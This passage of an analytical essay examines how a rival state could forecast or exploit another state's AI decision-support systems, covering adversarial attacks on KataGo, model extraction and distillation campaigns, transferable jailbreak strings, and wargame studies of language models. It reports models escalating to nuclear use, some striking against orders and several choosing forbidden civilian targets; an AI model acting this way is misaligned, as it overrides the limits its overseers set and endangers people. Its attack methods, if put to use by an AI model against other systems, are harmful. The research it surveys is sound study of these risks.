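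The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo only because it has learned what KataGo gets wrong. KataGo's estimates gave no useful warning, since they typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

Later attempts to fix the weakness had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

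- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 92 per cent of games, at 8 per cent of the computing cost of the defence.
- The researchers put a program through nine rounds of attack and repair. A fresh adversary, with less than 5 per cent of the program's training budget, still beat it in 81 per cent of games. This attack nearly stopped working when the program looked further ahead, though a different one kept winning.
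- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack adapted to it.

The defences increased the resources an attack requires, and Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any one fixed attack takes few resources. An opponent that keeps adapting is harder to stop.

This also happens in games other than Go. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an opponent trained against an agent that scored 240 in a simulated game when it played with a copy of itself. Against the new opponent, it scored 4.6. The agent had learned to play as if the two players would always move clockwise around each other, and the opponent exploited that. Finding such habits may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches, without training an opponent,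 for situations in which an agent plays badly.

### How much of this applies to advice

The Go results are good evidence that a system can perform superbly on average and still be easy to fool. A ministry that tests a warning system on a thousand past crises learns only how it handles crises that nobody designed to defeat it. The results also give some reason to worry that an attack developed against a surrogate could work on the real system. Without retraining, the adversarial program won only 6.1 per cent of games against one other strong program and 3.5 per cent against another. A person who understood the weakness transferred the attack much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversarial program's games. He then won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat a different program.

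The experiments also differ from the border case in other ways. The adversary played an enormous number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned after each one whether it had won. A foreign state sees a few crises a decade, and usually only the neighbour's visible behaviour in each. Go also has fixed rules and a board that both players can see. KataGo makes its own moves, whereas an officer can reject the AI's advice.

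That last difference may help less than it seems to. A person checking KataGo's moves would probably have caught its mistakes, because a human player would avoid them, but that person could see the whole board. The duty officer sees only a summary. If the software has misread the brigades in a way that looks plausible on paper, he has nothing to compare the summary with. Nobody has published an experiment like the one on KataGo that tests a working intelligence system and the people who use it, so any estimate of the risk there is a guess.

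### Why a state may want to be predictable

In the two-site game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the defender has no reason to help the attacker predict correctly. Most dealings between states are different, because both sides would usually prefer to avoid a war. Schelling points out that in such situations a player often cares more about making the other side anticipate its behaviour correctly than about disguising it.

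His example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 should he pay more than $16,000, and can prove this to the seller, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by limiting his own choices and making his next move obvious. Similarly, a threat to defend a border deters only if the other side believes the response will follow, so a state that seems likely to reconsider when the time comes is less convincing.

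Predictability can also calm a crisis. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, each of two armed states values peace at 1, striking first at 0.5, being struck at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. Both prefer peace, but each suspects that the other may attack anyway, through madness or error. If a state puts that chance at 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 to it and striking first only 0.4. At 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2, so it strikes in self-defence, and the other state, foreseeing this, strikes too. With these values, striking becomes the better choice above 50 per cent. Anything that makes a state's behaviour harder to predict could push a nervous rival's estimate above that threshold.

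Warning systems add another danger. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a flock of birds for one. If a state responds to fear by making its system more sensitive, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to make its own system more sensitive too. In the border case, the other state therefore has some interest in knowing that its neighbour's software won't report a lost convoy as an invasion.

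Military secrets pose a related problem. Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) discusses the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but the device can't deter because nobody else has been told about it yet. Revealing a real capability can weaken it, however, because an adversary who learns of it may find a countermeasure. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that states are more willing to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* adds that a state may reveal one during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

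By this reasoning, the neighbour might want to announce that its AI can spot three brigades within the hour, since this could discourage a surprise attack. But it would not want to explain how the AI tells a tank from a lorry covered by a tarpaulin.

### Red lines and daily choices

Much of the conflict between secrecy and deterrence disappears once a state separates what it will fight over from how it will fight. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the National Defense Strategy* (2018) said American forces should be "strategically predictable, but operationally unpredictable". Schelling had described a similar approach to limited war, in which a state makes its limits clear but randomises its air sorties within them. The neighbour should want everyone to know that it will fight if troops cross the border, but it has no reason to reveal which road its satellites will photograph on a given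 day.

Some decisions don't fit neatly on either side. A state may have to station troops in a disputed area to prove that it will defend it, but this also shows the enemy where the troops are. *Credible commitments*, a text on deterrence from the University of California, San Diego, explains that a clear red line invites salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to trigger the threatened response. If the rule about four brigades is public, it may deter a force of four, but it also shows an adversary that it can send three without triggering the response.

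Leaving the line vague has its own risks. An August 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, lists continued uncertainty about the American commitment to Taiwan as one factor that could raise the risk of war, though it notes fierce debate about how much each factor matters. In the border case, a reasonable compromise is to be clear about the response to an invasion but vague about how many brigades would raise the alert. A large exercise could still be misunderstood, but the two states could reduce that risk by notifying each other in advance.

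Keeping the software secret doesn't always help the defender, because an adversary can still act on a bad forecast. In the two-site game, a wrong forecast sends the attacker to a guarded site, which is good for the defender. But in a border dispute, a state that relies on a poor surrogate model may wrongly conclude that its neighbour won't fight for a particular district. The neighbour would then face a war that it could have prevented by making its intentions clear.

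## Studying public versions of the models governments use

A surrogate model is useful only as far as it resembles the system it stands in for. When a government buys a commercial model, a close surrogate is easier to find because the supplier sells much the same model to other customers.

Anyone with an account can question the public version. Some suppliers also publish the weights of related models. Google, whose Gemini was the first chatbot on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, releases the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models built with the same research. Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* explains whose instructions a model should follow when OpenAI, the customer building an application and the user disagree, and Anthropic has a comparable "constitution" for Claude. Most new frontier models come with a system card that reports test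 results and known faults. An adversary could learn from these cards, for example, whether a model tends to give way when a user disagrees with it.

All of this describes the public product. Anthropic says in its constitution that it has specialised models that don't fully fit the document, and a government's model may be one of them.

### From a public model to a forecast

To use a surrogate, the adversary first picks the public model closest to the one in the ministry. If it picks the wrong model, its later findings will describe a different system. News reports often name the supplier but rarely the version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lets American agencies use customised or home-built AI where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, so some systems have no public counterpart. Others may get one only later. The America First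 Policy Institute, an advocacy group, estimates that in early 2026 the models known only to the leading companies' staff were about two months ahead of the public ones.

The adversary then has to guess the prompt. Some of the standing instructions are easy to guess. In the United States, a public directive on analytic standards defines the words analysts use for probability (for example, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent), and an agency would probably tell its software to follow the directive. The documents included in the prompt are much harder to guess. In the border case, the adversary knows where its own brigades are and roughly what a satellite would see. But it doesn't know whether clouds hid the brigades, what the neighbour's spies reported that morning, or whether the software retrieved last year's report on the exercise.

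Because a language model's answers vary, the adversary runs the scenario many times and counts each answer. If 140 of 200 runs (70 per cent) give the answer "exercise", the usual margin of error puts the surrogate's true rate for that answer between about 64 and 76 per cent. Two thousand runs would narrow that range but would not show whether the surrogate resembles the real system.

Changing the guesses is a better test. If the share of "exercise" answers falls to 35 per cent when the adversary leaves out last year's report, the forecast depends on whether the real model has that report, which the adversary can't check. If the share stays near 70 per cent across ten different prompts and three different models, the adversary has more reason to trust the forecast, although all three models may differ from the real one in the same way.

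Even a perfect surrogate would leave an adversary with some doubt, because the analyst will probably ask her question only once. If the real system outputs "exercise" 70 per cent of the time, an adversary who forecasts "exercise" will be wrong about the answer she gets 30 per cent of the time. Any later editing of that answer, and the decisions people make, would add further uncertainty.

There is no public evidence that a state has used a surrogate this way, though researchers have tested public models in invented crises. A state could try it cheaply. Running ten versions of the prompt 200 times each would take 2,000 queries, which a single customer could send in a day without attracting much attention.

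### Copying a model through its answers

An adversary may prefer its own copy of a public model, since the supplier can withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

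Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made the idea widely known in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by copying models from the online services of Amazon and BigML. Many simple models multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. Each probability the service returns gives the customer an equation with the weights as unknowns. A customer with as many independent equations as unknowns can solve for all of them.

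In an invented example, a warning program counts only brigades and field hospitals. It estimates the chance of an attack at 12 per cent with neither, 18 per cent with only one brigade and 27 per cent with only one hospital. The effects of brigades and hospitals can be added together once each probability p is converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The three estimates become about −2, −1.5 and −1, so each brigade adds 0.5 and a hospital adds 1. Three brigades without a hospital give −2 + (3 × 0.5) = −0.5, or 38 per cent. Adding one hospital raises the total to 0.5, or 62 per cent. After three questions, the adversary knows that it can send all three brigades and keep the estimate below 50 per cent if it doesn't send the hospital.

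Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and little more than a minute to copy a handwritten-digit recognition model on Amazon's service. Nobody can copy a large language model this way, which has billions of weights and outputs text. In the closest public attempt, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to hinder the method.

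Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate another model's answers, but doesn't recover that model's weights. How well the student works as a surrogate depends on which questions the copier asked the original model. A student trained on answers about programming may write code much like the original's but interpret troop movements differently.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

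Companies already distil each other's models on a large scale, if the American accusations are right. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' questions with those of unrelated customers.

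Most of the questions were about coding, using software tools and tasks with many steps. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This is the closest thing to copying a model's judgement that Anthropic describes. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which shows how quickly a copier can keep up with changes.

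Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It didn't publish the underlying records, and it competes with the firms it accused. In a June letter, it made a larger accusation against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Reuters described the letter in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

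The American government made similar claims. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo to federal agencies, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with the companies under attack, work out good defensive practice with them and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes his concession that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can seem comparable on selected tests. That matters for forecasting because a copy that matches the original on a coding test may not match it on anything else.

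The memo named no companies, but on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web rightly takes this to mean that the government likely knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them.

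None of the six companies replied to requests for comment on the September accusations, but China's commerce ministry did respond. It called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The state-run newspaper also complained that the agencies had offered no evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers had said much the same in July about American claims that Moonshot copied its Kimi K3 model. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people accuse the American companies of training on others' data without permission.

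Chinese developers distil American models, and some have written about it openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026). In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to further train an Alibaba model. Sources disagree about how much China's progress depends on such copying. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An anonymous source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's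 next flagship model.

All these cases involve copying a model's capabilities. Neither the companies nor the government offered evidence that anyone had used a copy to forecast an American decision. Anthropic warns that copied capabilities could end up in foreign military and intelligence systems, but that warning concerns what a rival might build.

The lack of reported cases isn't very reassuring, though, because the companies' detection methods would probably miss a forecaster. Anthropic looks for enormous volumes of repetitive questions about a few valuable skills, while a forecaster might ask only two thousand questions about a border crisis, which could also come from a university course.

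One of the defences against copying could also affect forecasters. In September the agencies suggested that suppliers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. An adversary that built a surrogate from those answers would not know about the errors in it. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

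### Elbaum's argument

The computer scientist Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't have to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they "only need to harvest the logic" of the public models underneath. Elbaum is worried that the United States is losing its lead, although out of context the quotation sounds like a claim that China could forecast what the Pentagon's software will advise. The Pentagon builds its systems on commercial models, so if a rival can copy a model within months, the American advantage may be gone before the armed forces have finished installing it. He cites a public leaderboard on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent.

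One of his examples understates the cost of copying a model. He describes Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford project, as distilling Meta's Llama model for $600, when Llama had cost $82,000 to train. In fact, the project trained Llama to imitate an OpenAI model. The $600 covered only that additional training, because Meta had already paid to build Llama.

For forecasting, his phrase still raises the question of how much of a public model's "logic" remains in a classified system, since agencies can change a commercial model in ways an outsider can't see.

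Fine-tuning is one such change, and it can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Training a model on an agency's own reports is far more sensible, but it may also shift the model's judgement in areas where nobody intended a change. An adversary with the public version would see no sign of that shift.

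Suppliers also make their models refuse less often for government customers. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for American national security agencies in June 2025, it said that they refuse less often when given classified material. The public version may therefore hedge or decline where the government's version answers. An adversary could train the refusals out of an open-weight model, but the resulting model's judgement might differ from that of both the public and government versions.

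Secret data probably matters more than either. If an intercepted call that morning mentioned live ammunition, a model with the transcript could reasonably classify the activity as an attack, while an identical model without it classifies it as an exercise. Elbaum himself thinks the freshness and specificity of the data will matter most once rival models are about equally good, and he wants the Pentagon to keep feeding its models information from the theatre of operations. If it does, the public versions will become a worse guide to its systems.

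Some of his other advice has the opposite effect. He wants automatic tests to ensure that frequent updates don't break what a system already does well, so that commanders can trust it. That is sensible, but an old surrogate stays useful for longer if the system behaves the same way after every update.

Finally, the analyst edits the draft. If she reverses the conclusion, the adversary's forecast of the draft won't match what the duty officer reads. If she only corrects the name of a unit, as in the border case, the model's tendencies reach the duty officer mostly intact. An adversary can therefore realistically learn only general tendencies from a public model, such as how heavily it relies on precedent or how readily it describes ambiguous movements as routine. These tendencies are most useful when there is little secret evidence and the analyst is in a hurry.

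### How far one model predicts another

Public language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same design, had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies. An adversary using a public model as a surrogate may therefore not need to identify the government's supplier correctly.

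The study used questions with known answers, but nobody knows the right answer about the brigades until later. The models also all received the same question. A surrogate and a classified system would receive different documents, so their answers would probably agree less.

Attacks transfer much less evenly. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, used small open-weight models to find strings of text that make a model answer requests it should refuse, then tested the strings on commercial models. At best, they worked in more than 80 per cent of tests on GPT-3.5 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2 per cent on Claude 2. These models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the researchers' explanation for the difference is more likely to still apply. One of their open models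 had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why strings that worked on it also worked on GPT models. If so, distilling a model makes the copy more useful for finding the original's weaknesses.

A model trained to imitate another can still lack traits that the two would share if they came from the same underlying model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same underlying model on the numbers alone. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different origins. Models with the same origin thus seem to share something that isn't visible in their answers. An adversary that distils Claude into a Chinese model may get Claude's style of argument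 without all of its quirks, whereas an adversary with the original weights of an open model has both that model's style and its quirks from the start.

None of this research compares a classified system with the public model it came from, which is the comparison that matters most here. An agency could do this by giving both the same unclassified scenarios, but no agency has published such a comparison.

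### Open or closed weights

A ministry worried about surrogates might conclude that it should avoid open models, because an adversary with the weights can ask its 2,000 questions unobserved. The adversary can also study the model's inner workings, and it can train attacks against a copy that never changes, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

The supplier of a closed model can watch for suspicious customers, ban them, or withdraw the model. If Anthropic's account is right, though, resellers have kept supplying large numbers of banned customers. Forecasting also requires so few answers from a closed model that these controls may only slow a determined adversary down.

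Open models also have advantages for the defender. The ministry can run one without the supplier, so a commercial dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon can't leave it without a system. It can fine-tune the model without showing the supplier its data, and outside researchers can look for faults. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* argues that open-source software in general makes everyone more resilient, even when it exposes weaknesses. The American armed forces already accept this for ordinary software. According to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites all run on relatives of the open-source system Linux.

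Publishing a model's weaknesses helps the defender less than publishing a bug in Linux does. Programmers can usually fix a reported flaw in Linux, and the fix stays in place. The repairs to Go programs stopped the old attack but failed against new ones, and there is little reason to expect language models to be easier to repair.

If an adversary only wants to predict a model's output, whether its weights are open or closed probably matters less than how the ministry customizes it. An open model with secret fine-tuning and access to many secret documents may be harder to predict than a closed model that the ministry uses unchanged. Open weights are more helpful to an adversary looking for weaknesses to exploit, because a flaw in the original model may well survive fine-tuning.

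## How predictable AI advice is in simulated crises

A surrogate is useful to an adversary only if the real system's advice follows some pattern. Outsiders can't test a classified system for such patterns, so researchers have tested public models in wargames, which are simulated crises where players choose a state's moves.

### Consistency and leaning

AI advice can be predictable because it is consistent or because it has a leaning. Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. A leaning is a tendency across many runs or questions, such as recommending force more often than other models do, or more readily to one country than to another.

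In a hypothetical test, researchers ask two models 1,000 times each what a frigate should do about an approaching boat. Model A's answer is "hold fire" in 60 per cent of runs, "warning shots" in 30 per cent and "fire" in 10 per cent. The chance that two runs agree is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Model B's shares for the same answers are 30, 40 and 30 per cent, so two runs agree only 34 per cent of the time. Someone who always forecasts each model's most common answer will be right 60 per cent of the time about A and 40 per cent about B. Neither model is consistent, but their response patterns clearly differ, since B's answer is "fire" three times as often as A's.

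Inconsistency is also a problem for the system's owner. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues use the term "predictability problem" for the fact that people who deploy an AI system can't always foresee its output. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists this problem among the operational risks of military decision support. A ministry could make itself harder to predict by using a system that gives erratic advice, but it would then have to act on that advice.

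### Leanings that differ by model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested five public models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a chat version of Llama 2, as national decision-makers in simulated crises that involved invasions and cyberattacks. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree, and most occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. Some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, so a forecaster could have expected the models to escalate but not predicted when. These models are now obsolete, but Help Net Security also describes a later test of twelve newer ones, including OpenAI's o1, in which some launched nuclear strikes against orders and better reasoning didn't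 remove the behaviour.

Human players escalate too, so these results mean little without a human comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait in which many Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group. Each team could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game separately, each simulating whole teams, for 80 games per set-up.

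How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the experts did for 16 of the 21 actions. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were no closer to the humans. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often than the other two models, which more often chose intelligence-gathering and cyber operations. In the conference version of the study, which had 107 experts and two models, Lamparth and colleagues estimated the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on firing at about 23 percentage points, plus or minus nine.

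Wargames are cumbersome to repeat for every new model. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses short questions instead. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers then swapped different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible responses. Because only the countries change between versions of a scenario, the test can show whether a model treats them differently.

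Jensen and colleagues found that Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models tested showed some bias by country, and they often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A ministry in London and one in Beijing could therefore ask the same model the same question and get systematically different advice. Jensen's team doesn't claim that the milder advice is better, since such questions often have no correct answer.

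The benchmark also included the larger version of Llama 3.1, which Jensen and colleagues did not list among the most escalatory models. An adversary that studies a small open model because it comes from the same family as the ministry's large one may therefore misjudge how escalatory the large one is. The study's conclusions call for some caution, partly because four of its seven authors worked at Scale AI, which sells the Pentagon a fine-tuned Llama and so benefits from the finding that unmodified models are risky and need correcting.

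Drinkall measured a narrower tendency, towards harming civilians. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played states at war in 90 simulations across three regions. All three models chose some civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall's index of the civilian casualties the models tolerated also rose as the fighting went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. An adversary that tested a model only at the start of a crisis would have underestimated how much civilian harm it would accept later.

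### Answers that change with chance and wording

A staff officer is more likely to ask for a recommendation in plain text than to choose from a list, and plain-text answers vary a lot. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise the president in a version of the same Taiwan Strait crisis. They ran 20 simulations per model and collected 20 answers in each.

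To compare the answers, they used software that represents the meaning of each word in context as numbers and scores how far apart two texts are. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. They first tested the score on texts they had altered in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

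By this measure, no two answers from any model were consistent. GPT-4 varied the most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied the least. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer recommended holding talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defences, and permission to use flares or sound cannons against militia boats.

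The score may exaggerate how unpredictable this advice is for an adversary's purposes. Neither answer recommended an attack, and both began with diplomacy. An adversary could not have relied on either answer to predict whether the destroyer would leave, but it would have been right both times about whether the Americans would shoot first.

Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word fragment. Lowering it from the usual 1.0 to 0.2 made the answers more alike, but they still differed in substance. Shrivastava and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so that the software always took the most probable fragment, and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models tested, the rewording caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2. An adversary that guesses the right scenario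 but phrases it differently from the analyst may therefore get different advice, even from the same model.

Two other results are more encouraging for a forecaster. The answers varied less when the researchers added a specific incident, in which an American ship misfires and kills Chinese crew members. The researchers suggest this is because fewer responses make sense after a particular event. A state that stages an incident might therefore find the advice about it easier to predict than advice about a general rise in tension. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference to how consistent most models' answers were. This is compatible with the country bias that Jensen and colleagues found, because a name can change which answer is most common without making the answers more varied.

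Standing instructions can change which way a model leans, sometimes in a surprising direction. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without three presidential priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 did not, but it chose two of the options for holding fire less often. An adversary that guessed the instructions correctly but tested them on the wrong model could misjudge their effect.

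A newer experiment shows how much of a model's leaning can come from its instructions. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against a Russia run by ChatGPT. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime, and penalised escalation.

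Over five turns the AI kept up steady pressure short of open conflict. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. Participants found the pressure predictable, and it sometimes seemed decided in advance, regardless of what NATO did. The prompt allowed for reactions, such as raising the defence ministry's weight by 0.1 after a NATO attack, but these adjustments were too small to change the AI's behaviour noticeably.

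Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to how such models are trained. Specialists on Russia who reviewed the game thought the Kremlin was more volatile and more inclined to take risks. One game isn't enough to tell whether the AI would play the same way again. But anyone who had read the prompt could have guessed, without running a model, that the AI would avoid open conflict.

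### How an adversary can profit from a leaning

An adversary can exploit a slight tendency in an AI's advice without being able to predict each recommendation, much as a casino makes money from slightly favourable odds without knowing where the roulette ball will land.

Suppose a state can send patrol boats into disputed waters. It gains one point if a trip is unopposed and loses one if it is opposed. If it thinks the neighbour is equally likely to oppose a trip or hold back, it has no reason to go. It then learns that the neighbour's decision-support system recommends holding back 60 per cent of the time. If officers always follow the system, each trip gains the state 0.2 points on average (0.6 − 0.4). After ten trips, the state has a 63 per cent chance of being ahead and a 17 per cent chance of being behind. After fifty, its chance of being ahead is about 90 per cent, though it still can't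 be sure what will happen on the next trip.

As in the duty-officer example, human judgement reduces this advantage. If officers again do the opposite of what the system recommends 30 per cent of the time, the neighbour holds back on 54 per cent of trips (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), and the average gain falls to 0.08. The calculation also assumes that the neighbour doesn't change its behaviour, but over fifty trips it probably would.

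The size of the possible loss matters even more. If the neighbour sinks the boat when it opposes a trip, and that loss is five times the gain from an unopposed trip, the state needs the neighbour to hold back more than five times in six for a trip to be worthwhile. A slight leaning towards restraint is therefore most useful for small moves that a state can repeat. It is a poor basis for an invasion, which the state can try only once and in which it could lose far more than a boat.

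### Models that had to forecast each other

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this situation. Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, forecast each other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave them scores of up to 1,000, which the models didn't see.

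| Model making the forecast | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 points | Overestimated its opponent by 6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 points | Underestimated its opponent by 43 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 points | Overestimated its opponent by 55 points |

These results are respectable, but the 50-point margin is generous at the lower end of the scale. Major conventional operations score 80 and nuclear signalling scores 125, so a forecast of the first would count as within range even if the opponent chose the second. The models also had a complete record of their opponent's earlier statements and actions, which no foreign ministry has for another state's software.

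Some tendencies were very stable. None of the three models chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender, even when losing badly. Claude escalated as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack in 10 of its 14 games, and it never went further in any game. It usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but once it moved to nuclear actions, it often did more than it had announced. Its opponents didn't adapt to this, although they had access to the record.

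GPT-5.2's results show that an adversary can exploit a model's tendency towards restraint, but that relying on it can backfire. In games without a deadline, the other models came to predict GPT-5.2's restraint and escalated against it, and it lost all four games. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. Its highest action in each game had a median of 175 points without a deadline and 900 with one.

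In one of the deadline games, Gemini predicted on turn 19 that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional force, because its threats often went further than its actions. This forecast fit most of GPT-5.2's earlier behavior, but on the most consequential turn GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes. The simulation, which sometimes escalates actions at random to represent accidents, then turned these strikes into all-out nuclear war.

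Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a looming defeat can override, but acknowledges that outsiders can't prove this. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. With only 21 games, the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's leaning as fixed. An adversary that measured a model's restraint in calm conditions might rely on it in a crisis with an ultimatum, where it no longer holds.

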